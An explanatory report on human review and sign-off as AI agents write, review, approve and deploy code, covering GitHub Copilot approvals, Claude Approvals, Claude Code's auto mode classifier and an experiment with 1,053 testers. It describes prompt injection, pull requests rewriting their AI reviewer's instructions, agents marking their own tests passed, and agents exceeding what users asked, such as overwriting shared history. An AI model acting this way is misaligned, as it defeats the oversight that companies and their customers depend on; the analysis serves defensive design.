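# Human review and sign-off when AI systems automate deployment decisions

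## What a deployment sign-off is and what it is for

A deployment sign-off is a recorded approval, by an identified person, for software or an AI system to go into real use. The person who signs takes responsibility for the decision. Sign-off is usually one step in a longer procedure, in which colleagues review a change, testers try it out and someone keeps the records. AI systems can now write the change, test it, gather the evidence and release it, and some organisations let them give the approval too.

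A sign-off records a deployment decision, which may concern an ordinary software change, such as fixing a fault, adding a feature or altering a setting in a service the company already runs. It may also concern AI itself, when an organisation puts an AI system into use for the first time or replaces its model with a newer version. A reviewer can read the altered lines in an ordinary software change and work out roughly what they will do. A new model version consists of an enormous quantity of altered numbers that nobody can interpret this way, so the approver has to rely on tests of how the model behaves. The two kinds of change can look alike in the records. A company that moves its customer-service assistant to a newer model may edit only the model's name on one line of a settings file, and a reviewer who judges changes by their length would approve it with little scrutiny.

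### The deployment pipeline

Changes reach users through a deployment pipeline, the ordered steps of review, testing, staging, release and monitoring. The idea came out of projects at the software consultancy ThoughtWorks in the mid-2000s. In *Patterns*, a page on the Continuous Delivery website, one of the engineers involved recalls that on one project it took weeks to get a new build into an environment for full testing, and the first release to production (the live system that customers use) took an entire weekend. Scripts eventually cut deployment time to less than an hour.

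In the resulting pattern, each time a developer saves a change to the shared code store, a server automatically builds the software into a package and runs quick tests on it, within a few minutes. If these tests fail, the team has to fix the fault before anyone adds more work. If they pass, longer tests begin. The team can then release a version that passes those on demand for manual exploration, performance testing, staging (a close copy of the live system) and production. The team builds the package only once, so that it releases the same version it tested. This also matters for sign-off, because an approval means little if a different version goes live.

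An approval gate is a point in the pipeline that a change cannot pass until someone or something approves it. Some pipelines have no gate before production. ESDC DevCoP's *Continuous Integration / Continuous Delivery*, a guide for developers in the Canadian government, distinguishes continuous delivery, where a person or an approval process starts the deployment, from continuous deployment, where a successful build starts it. Engineers could therefore deploy without a person's approval long before AI agents existed. They could also split the approval in two, as *Patterns* recommends, by separating the technical decision to deploy from the business decision to launch. A feature toggle, for instance, keeps new code inactive in the live system until somebody turns it on.

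### A new refund limit, by hand and by agent

Suppose a payment company automatically refunds claims of up to 50 euros, sends larger claims to its staff, and now wants to raise the limit to 200 euros. The only change is to one number, which becomes 20,000 because the service stores amounts in cents.

With manual gates, the change takes nearly two weeks, although typing the new number takes only a minute. A product manager first writes a request that gives the purpose, the expected effect and a date. A developer changes the number and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. A colleague reads it, asks why no test covers a claim of exactly 200 euros, and approves it once the developer has added one. A tester tries some refunds in staging. The change then waits for the Thursday meeting of the change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside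 the team. The board asks whether the fraud department has agreed and how the company would undo the change, and then assigns a slot. On Tuesday night an operations engineer installs the new version and watches the refund totals for an hour, ready to roll back to the previous version.

A European payment company must follow the EU's technical rules on financial firms' computer systems, published on EUR-Lex. Article 17 of these rules covers all software changes, however small. Firms must verify that each change meets security requirements and keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. They must also document the change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes, and decide in advance how to abort it or recover if it fails. For larger projects, such as a move to the cloud, *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience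 Act (DORA)* (2026), by Christopher Aquilina of Malta's financial supervisor, also encourages firms to have their management body explicitly approve scope, budget and risk tolerance, and to test the rollback procedure as well as write it.

Now the company gives the same request to an agent, an AI system that carries out steps itself. Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows*, a training unit for developers, describes one way to do it. The agent opens a pull request that contains its plan and a risk level, and automated checks run. Where necessary, the platform requests a review from the "code owners", the people registered as responsible for that part of the code, and the change can merge once they approve. Deployment to production then requires another explicit approval. Microsoft advises requiring human approval for merges, deployments and access to secrets such as passwords, but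 not for analysis, formatting and routine checks. Under this scheme, two people review the change to the refund limit, and the delay is the time their reviews take.

The company could remove those two people as well. The agent would then write the number and a test for it, a second model would review the pull request, and a successful build would go straight to production, where the agent would watch the refund totals. This might take twenty minutes. But suppose the agent mistakenly writes 200,000 cents, a limit of 2,000 euros, and then writes a test that checks that the service pays a claim of 200,000 cents. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. Human developers who write their own tests do this too, which is one reason to have somebody else look. A reviewer who compared the number with the original request could still catch the mistake. Otherwise it would have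 to be caught through monitoring, after the service had paid some refunds of 2,000 euros. Even if the number were right, nobody would have asked the fraud department whether a 200-euro limit is wise.

### The four jobs of a sign-off

In the manual process, approvals caught errors, separated duties, established who was responsible and left evidence. There was little reason to treat these as separate jobs, because the same few people did them all in the same few steps.

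Formal sign-off has a rather poor record of catching errors, which is the purpose most people think of first. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports that approval by an outside board or a senior manager slowed delivery, and that there was no evidence it was associated with fewer failed changes. DZone's *Change Control Doesn't Work* quotes the UK's Financial Conduct Authority as finding that change advisory boards approved over 90% of major changes. A high approval rate does not prove that a board is useless, since teams may prepare better when they expect questions. DORA's result is also a correlation, and it dates from 2019, before agents wrote much code. Still, the two findings together make it hard to defend the board as a way to catch mistakes. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests. The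 refund limit example suggests why, since someone who works on the payment code is more likely to notice an extra zero than a manager with a one-line summary.

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. It guards against dishonesty as much as error. For example, a developer with sole control of the refund limit could raise it, claim a few refunds and lower it again. The EU rules for financial firms cover both dangers, "unintentional alteration or intentional manipulation". An agent that writes, tests and releases a change has the end-to-end control that the rule exists to prevent, and so does anyone who can steer the agent, possibly including an outsider. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent has to process, such as a customer's complaint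 about a refund. Using a second agent as approver may or may not solve this. Article 17 of the EU rules requires independence between "functions" but does not specify that a function must consist of people, which leaves room to argue over whether two copies of one model are independent.

A deployment sign-off names the person responsible for the decision, so that a customer, a regulator or a court can find them if something goes wrong. This is difficult when an AI agent makes the decision because, as Microsoft puts it, agents "don't carry responsibility for outcomes". People who will have to answer for a decision also have a reason to look at it closely beforehand, at least while they have the time.

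The last purpose of a sign-off is to provide evidence. Auditors may want to know months later who approved the new limit and on what basis, and DORA notes that compliance managers rely on the approval process to show that somebody authorised each change. Automated systems record this evidence well, whereas a manual file contains only what people remembered to write down. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build the software around AI models, describes logs that capture every model call, tool use and decision branch, along with traces that link each action to its cause. But even a perfect log can show that an approval took place without showing much about how much thought went into it.

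Because the jobs are separable, a pipeline can automate one of them and leave the others undone.

| Automated step | Job it takes over | What it can leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run on every change | Catching the errors that somebody thought to test for | Nobody has decided that the change is a good idea, and nobody answers for it |
| The platform stops authors from approving their own changes | Separating duties | The other person may approve without reading |
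| The system logs every command and approval | Leaving evidence | The log stores a bad change as faithfully as a good one |
| The pipeline puts a manager's name on each release | Fixing responsibility, on paper | The manager may have seen none of the releases |

The case in the last row is probably the easiest to miss from outside, because the file has a name, a date and passed tests. An auditor who checks only for those will find nothing wrong.

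### Where the person stands

Automation also changes when a person gets involved. People can approve each action before it happens, approve a whole class of actions in advance, or let the system act and monitor the results.

Traditionally, a person approves each action before it happens. With agents, this often takes the form of a permission prompt, which asks the person for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. This arrangement gives the person the most control over each step but also takes the most attention, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. Its coding tool, Claude Code, therefore offers a mode in which the user edits and approves the agent's whole plan before it is carried out, instead of approving each step, and can still intervene later.

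Advance approval goes further. The payment company could decide that any refund limit up to 250 euros may go live without an individual sign-off, provided that the tests pass and fraud losses stay below a certain figure. People then use their judgement to set the conditions, and whoever set them is responsible for the changes they allow. This saves a great deal of time on routine changes, and DORA considers it a mistake to put every change through the same process. But badly chosen conditions let through every bad change that meets them, rather than the single change a careless sign-off would let through.

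A monitor intervenes after the system has acted. Zhou and colleagues describe systems in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the work continues, and others in which the agent runs alone until a warning sign, such as an irreversible step or low confidence, makes it stop and ask. Monitoring depends on the person noticing a problem in time and being able to undo it. A rollback restores the old refund limit within minutes but does not recover money already paid out. Because some effects can't be undone, systems that act on the world need different checks from systems that only store or report information.

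As users of agents gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, as summarised by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, but the figures don't show whether they catch as many mistakes as before.

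Many arrangements mix the positions. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent has advance permission to read and search freely but needs approval at the time to edit or execute anything. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* describes a framework that also combines limits on an agent's powers with checkpoints that require a person's approval.

### The EU AI Act's terms and dates

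The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal purposes. A deployer need not release any software. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is its deployer and the vendor is the provider; a bank that builds its own is both. The Act places its main duties, including human oversight, on high-risk AI systems. These include stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, and systems built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's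 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cooley attributes these delays, of sixteen and twelve months, mainly to late technical standards. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so redesigning a credit-scoring model could bring a bank's older system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The new refund limit falls outside the Act because it is a fixed number in ordinary payment software.

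## Approving a code change when AI writes and reviews it

A company that wants somebody to check every code change usually enforces this through the platform that stores its code. Since September 2026, Microsoft's GitHub has allowed an AI system's approval to satisfy such a rule, and Anthropic launched a similar product in November. The effect depends on what the platform required before.

### How a pull request gets through the gate

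Suppose the payment company keeps its code in a GitHub repository and releases software to customers from the main branch. An administrator can protect that branch so that a change reaches it only through a pull request with enough approvals. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the available settings, most of which are optional.

The developer who raises the refund limit puts the new number on a separate branch and opens a pull request. GitHub counts approvals from people with write permission until they reach the number the administrator has set. If the company requires review by code owners and the payments team owns the file, that team has to approve too. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a finer rule that lets a company require a set number of approvals from named teams for chosen files. For example, payments code might need two approvals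 from the payments team and one from the fraud department, while a help page might need only one approval from anybody.

GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. If a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to make a change, that developer's approval does not count towards the required number either, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and another reviewer has to approve. Otherwise, the developer who requested the change could be the only person to review it.

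Approvals can also lapse. GitHub stores the difference between the old and new code at the moment of approval and, if the company has turned on the setting, dismisses the approval when that difference changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a page of security advice for software projects, recommends this because a developer may add a bug after the review, or an attacker may wait for the approval and slip in dangerous code just before the merge. A milder setting keeps the old approvals but requires someone other than the last person to push code to approve the latest push. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams that worry about attackers hijacking approved changes.

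The administrator can also require certain automated checks to pass before a merge, but any person or program with write permission can set the result of a check. An agent with that permission could mark its own tests as passed unless the administrator specifies which app must set the result. By default, administrators can ignore all of these rules. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* forbid anyone to bypass the pull request. They also require at least one approval, dismissal of earlier approvals after new commits, approval of the latest push, and passing checks. Review by code owners is optional.

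### More changes than reviewers can read

These rules assume that enough people have time to review, which was no longer true at Anthropic by March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely.

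On a hypothetical team, ten reviewers each do six careful reviews a day, so together they can handle 60 pull requests. If AI agents raise submissions to 90 a day, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 600, which is ten days of work for the whole team. The reviewers could keep up by doing nine reviews a day, but each review would then get only two thirds of the time.

If an AI system approves the 40% of changes that are low-risk, it handles 36 of the 90 daily changes and leaves 54 for people, who can review 60. The queue stops growing, and the six spare reviews a day would clear the old backlog in 100 working days.

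This estimate is a little too generous, because the 54 remaining changes are the hard ones. The figure of six reviews a day per person was an average over easy and hard changes. If an easy review takes half as long as a hard one, and 40% of the original reviews were easy, the same ten people can do only 48 hard reviews a day. The backlog then grows by six a day even with the AI system's help. The company has to hire more reviewers, let reviewers hurry, or classify more changes as low-risk.

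The pressure towards that last choice grows with volume. If people can carefully review 60 changes of average difficulty a day, an AI system has to approve a third of the changes at 90 submissions a day and half at 120. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. A twelvefold rise would bring the invented company to 720 submissions a day. People could then read only one in twelve, and nearly every change would have to be classed as "low-risk".

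### Copilot's approval counts

For a long time, GitHub Copilot could comment on pull requests but not approve them, and by default it still only comments. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't affect the merge. If administrators have turned approvals on, Copilot can also submit a formal approval, which counts toward the required approvals just as a colleague's would. Copilot approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels. Enterprise administrators can keep them off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn them on or off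 for all its repositories, choose particular repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can then limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths.

New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Copilot does not automatically review the change again unless the team has configured it to, so somebody may have to request a new review. GitHub says a review typically takes under 30 seconds.

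Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests starting with low-risk code and measuring the outcome before going further. A team could, for instance, let Copilot approve documentation and test fixtures (the sample data that tests run on) and reserve authentication and payments for people. Test code is riskier than it looks, because a test can repeat the mistake in the code, as in the refund example. A company that lets an AI system approve tests on its own should at least have a person read the tests for payment code.

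A subtler weakness is that a pull request can alter the instructions for its own review. Teams can tell Copilot how to review by writing guidance into files in the repository, and GitHub notes that Copilot reads these files from the branch with the proposed changes. This lets a team try out new guidance before merging it. However, a dishonest developer, or an agent that an outsider has misled, could write in these files that the refund code needs no scrutiny. Copilot might well ignore this, but it would still be prudent to exclude the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

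Copilot's code review also covers changes written by Copilot's own agent. These used to get only a limited review when the review was requested automatically. GitHub has since extended the full review to them and removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per pull request. When GitHub announced that Copilot could approve pull requests, it did not exclude those written by Copilot's agent. The person who asked the agent for a change cannot approve it, but the company's settings may allow a second instance of Copilot to do so.

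### Claude Ship and its policy file

In March 2026, Anthropic described approving a pull request as "still a human call". Eight months later, it launched Claude Ship, a set of three agents. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Code Review searches a pull request for bugs, PR Steward repairs failing tests and responds to reviewers' comments, and Claude Approvals decides whether the change has the approvals it needs. PR Steward cannot approve or merge pull requests. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are in beta.

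In Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a team writes its approval policy in a file in the repository. Each rule names the files it covers, the number of people who must approve (the "seats") and whether Claude may also approve. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies. A rule can also depend on facts about the change, such as who opened the pull request or how many lines it changes. It can also use classifiers, which are models that answer a question the team has written in plain language, such as how risky the change is.

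The refund limit shows why the choice of condition matters. A rule that sends only large changes to people would let this change through because it is one line long. A classifier might not recognise that the line controls money. A rule that requires two people to approve changes to any file in the payments folder would catch it, and no other rule could override that requirement because the strictest rule applies.

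The seats are easy to misread, however. By default the author of a change can fill one. Two seats therefore mean one colleague besides the author, and one seat means that nobody else has to look. With zero seats, a change that a bot wrote can merge without any person having seen it. Anthropic warns of further gaps:

- The policy blocks a merge only if the team has also told GitHub to require the Claude Approvals check.
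- Where GitHub demands one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
- A rule that lets Claude approve does not by itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Teams have to make approval conditional on a passed review themselves.

Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe mode, in which Claude posts the decision it would have made but approves nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends enforcing the policy once Claude's decisions match those of the team's own reviewers. This is a sensible test of whether the policy reproduces current practice, but if the reviewers have been skimming, a policy that matches them will be equally lenient.

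In *Claude Approvals*, an engineer's critique of the product, Mawer (2026) calls the idea sound but objects that the permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer a team's agents unguarded. Changes to those files affect how all later code is written and reviewed. Anthropic has protected some of them in Claude Ship, whose /ship command makes Claude open a pull request and look after it for up to seven days. According to Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, the command does not commit changes to files that set rules, so the developer has to commit those by hand. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, so a pull request cannot loosen the rule that applies to itself. It could loosen the rule for the next one, which is a good reason to require two people for any change to the policy file.

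Mawer also proposes that classifiers should only add reviewers, never remove them. A classifier's mistake would then lead, at worst, to an unnecessary review or a missed extra one, and the usual number of people would still look at the change. But this restriction wouldn't shorten the review queue. In the invented company, fixed rules about files, such as letting Claude approve documentation, would have to select the 36 changes a day that people no longer read. Those are 40% of the company's changes, and in many teams such rules would cover a smaller share.

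### What happened when a team cut human review

Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further with this than most teams that have written publicly about it. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Wang says the team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without increasing incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo).

At Anthropic, Claude runs the tests on a change, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the work that led to it. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. Only the findings that survive the vote appear on the pull request. A separate security review follows, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A classifier then determines whether the change needs zero, one or two human reviewers, although changes to some files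 always need at least one. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off a feature that causes problems.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is the best available evidence that a team can cut human review without an obvious loss of quality, but it comes from the company that sells the product. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted about 20% more changes than before. Reverts also leave out faults that nobody noticed and faults that the team fixed with a further change. The team changed many other things during this period, so the figures cannot show how much human reviewers would have caught.

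An earlier figure from Anthropic has a similar limit, because substantive comments are not necessarily correct. After the company introduced Code Review, the proportion of its pull requests that received such comments rose from 16% to 54%. This suggests that human reviewers had little to say about most changes, which fits the complaint about skimming. Automated review can also run for many rounds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. Under the rule on new commits, a colleague's approval lapses if an agent then pushes a fix, so it makes sense to call in people only after the agents have finished.

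Wang acknowledges that code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code across the team. If that knowledge were lost, it would take a long time to show up in revert rates. According to InfoQ, Anthropic says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase. This was probably true of many large programs before AI, but a person who has read none of the recent changes will find it harder to take over if the agents fail.

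Other organisations keep people in the process and use AI to decide which changes they spend time on. The telecommunications company TELUS uses all three of the Claude Ship agents. In a testimonial on Anthropic's product page, a director of engineering there says "we keep a human in the loop" and that this person's time is spent on the changes that need it. The testimonial includes no figures to compare with the Claude Code team's.

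### Whether one model can check another's work

Every automated reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) praises the process but considers this its weak point. Paddo's own logs include 51 cases in which a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug.

That is 57%, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often Claude misses serious bugs, because the log covers one developer's work and people tend to ask for a second opinion on changes that worry them. The log also doesn't show that the second reviewer had to be a different model, since a fresh review by Claude or a colleague might have found some of the same bugs. It does show that review by one AI left a good deal to find. Two copies of a model share their training and may miss the same bugs, and using a different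 model is an easy way to reduce that risk.

Better bug-finding would still not ensure separation of duties, because a dishonest change to the refund limit may contain no bug. A developer who can influence what the AI reviewer reads, or merge changes to the reviewer's policy, controls both the code change and its approval.

The pull request record can hide the fact that the same model wrote and approved a change. Copilot's agent opens pull requests under its own name, so GitHub records the code as machine-written and does not count the approval of the person who asked for it. The /ship command, by contrast, opens the pull request under the developer's name. If Claude wrote the change and then approves it, GitHub shows a human author and an AI approver, although Claude did both and the developer is the only person involved. An auditor who compares the two names would conclude that authorship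 and approval were properly separated.

A rule that asks for "at least one approval", as the UK Health Security Agency's does, became more ambiguous in September 2026 because approvers no longer had to be people. Organisations that use such a rule as evidence for auditors now have to decide what it means. For sensitive code, the safest course is to state in writing that at least one approver must be a person other than the one who commissioned the change.

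### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In March 2026 Amazon reportedly moved in the opposite direction and added people, after its shopping site and app had failed for some customers, who could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both the press account and Amazon's reply.

The Financial Times, citing internal emails and briefings, reported that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", some of them linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which is based on the same report, adds that the briefing listed new uses of AI,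 for which safeguards were not yet fully established, among the causes.

Amazon disputed much of this. It described the meeting as a regular weekly review of operations and denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed such a sign-off. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, was not involved in any of them. Earlier reports had suggested that Amazon's AI coding tools may have contributed to two outages at Amazon Web Services.

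The internal briefing and Amazon's denial could both be accurate about the cause. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes Amazon's explanation that, in the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Such a change is AI-assisted even though no AI wrote the code. The two accounts conflict directly on the sign-off rule. Treadwell's email may have described a plan that Amazon then dropped or narrowed, but that is a guess. Wharton treats the additional senior reviews as established fact, but Amazon's denial makes this doubtful.

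If Amazon's explanation is correct, a rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have covered the incident, because a person wrote the code. A senior engineer might have noticed that the wiki was out of date. An AI reviewer with access to the same wiki might have made the same inference as the first agent and approved the change.

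## Approving an agent's actions while it runs

Code review comes too late for some mistakes. A coding agent runs commands while it works, and a command can delete a database or send customer records to an outsider without changing the code that a reviewer later reads. Many agents therefore stop and ask their user for approval before they act. In August 2026 Anthropic began to have a second model make this decision in Claude Code instead of the user. It also published an experiment in which the model caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

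### From permission prompts to standing permission

Claude Code used to show a permission prompt for every shell command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a developer at the payment company asks the agent to find out why a refund test fails. The agent needs separate approval to run the test, install a missing package, restart a local server and run the test again. By the evening the developer may have answered a hundred prompts, nearly all of them about harmless commands.

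Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allowed shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The more prompts people get, the less attention they give each one, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

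A 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. Damage reports are more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, traced 105 of 290 reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Paying more attention to such a prompt would not have helped the user much.

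### What the classifier sees and blocks

According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode generally lets Claude read files and edit those in its working folder without approval. A classifier, rather than the user, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and network requests. The user's narrow standing rules still apply, but Claude Code suspends very broad ones because they would let the riskiest commands skip this review.

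The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, or the text of files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for these omissions: a plausible excuse from the agent might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and an attacker might plant instructions in a web page. However, without this text the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

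A quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking checks each action first. Only flagged actions go on to a slower stage, in which the model reasons about the case. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the slower stage also raised the share of bad actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's shared history.

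By default, the classifier blocks the agent from deploying to production, running database migrations, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outsiders, disabling automated checks, and merging pull requests that no human has approved. Users can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only by naming the specific action. For example, "you can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch. Users can also add limits, such as "don't push", but in a long session that message may drop out of the text the classifier receives. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

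By default, the classifier allows Claude to push changes to any branch of the current repository, including the main one, as long as the content breaks no other rule. If the payment company releases whatever reaches its main branch and has not protected that branch on GitHub, Claude could put a new refund limit into use without a pull request or an approval prompt.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these thresholds. In a run with nobody present, Claude skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest. Repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, so users will learn that the prompts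 they still get are mostly false alarms. But the same prompt appears when an agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

Auto mode began as an option on one business plan and became the default in stages. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. In late October, Anthropic extended it to most of its other apps on those plans. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, including those that large companies buy through cloud providers. Administrators can turn it off, and organisations that use the settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual prompts.

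### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic supports the change with a controlled experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a study described to them as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic then tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

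The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier alone caught 800, the testers alone caught 6, both caught the same 137, and neither caught the remaining 110.

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

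If a company used both, and either could stop a command, they would catch 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The person would catch six that the other missed, about half a percentage point, and would have to answer every prompt to do so.

People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. If the two checks were independent, people would have caught these commands at the same 13.6% rate as commands overall, stopping about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, so human review corrected few of its mistakes.

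The result gets much worse if the person can overrule the classifier. If every blocked command went to a user for a final decision, and users decided as these testers did, the gate would stop only the 137 commands that both the classifier and the testers caught, or 13%. A user who knows that the classifier blocked a command would presumably be more careful. But a company that adds a human override because it expects two checks to be safer than one should find out how often people use it to approve blocked commands.

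Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Shorter sessions would therefore not have made the permission prompt reliable.

### How much the experiment proves

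Anthropic designed the study, chose the commands and reported the results. It also sells Claude Code, which auto mode makes more useful by letting the agent work for hours without waiting for anybody. A block rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, and the study doesn't give false alarm rates for either side. The earlier figure of 0.4% suggests that the classifier's higher block rate doesn't come from blocking everything, but that figure comes from different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

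The testers were not working on their own code either. A developer about to wipe the payment company's customer database has much more to lose than a contractor in a practice environment, and may see at once that the command names the live system. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. These differences seem unlikely to account for all of the 75-percentage-point gap, but they could easily account for some of it.

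Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that share their data. A model graded the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in either mode overall. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions out of equal totals, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode ones. Users also chose their mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have worked differently.

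Outside firms have tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks meant to get past it, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is a good result for the models but little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode's protection.

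Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers wrote earlier that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. Some customers also turn it off for certain work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. At the robotics company Nuro, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf.

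This advice seems to conflict with a study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The two are compatible if someone who chooses to check ten important commands does much better than someone answering the sixtieth routine prompt. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

### Why overseers miss errors

The result is consistent with research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists have studied since long before AI agents existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A permission prompt also makes rejecting harder than approving, because approving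 takes one keystroke and rejecting means working out what to do instead.

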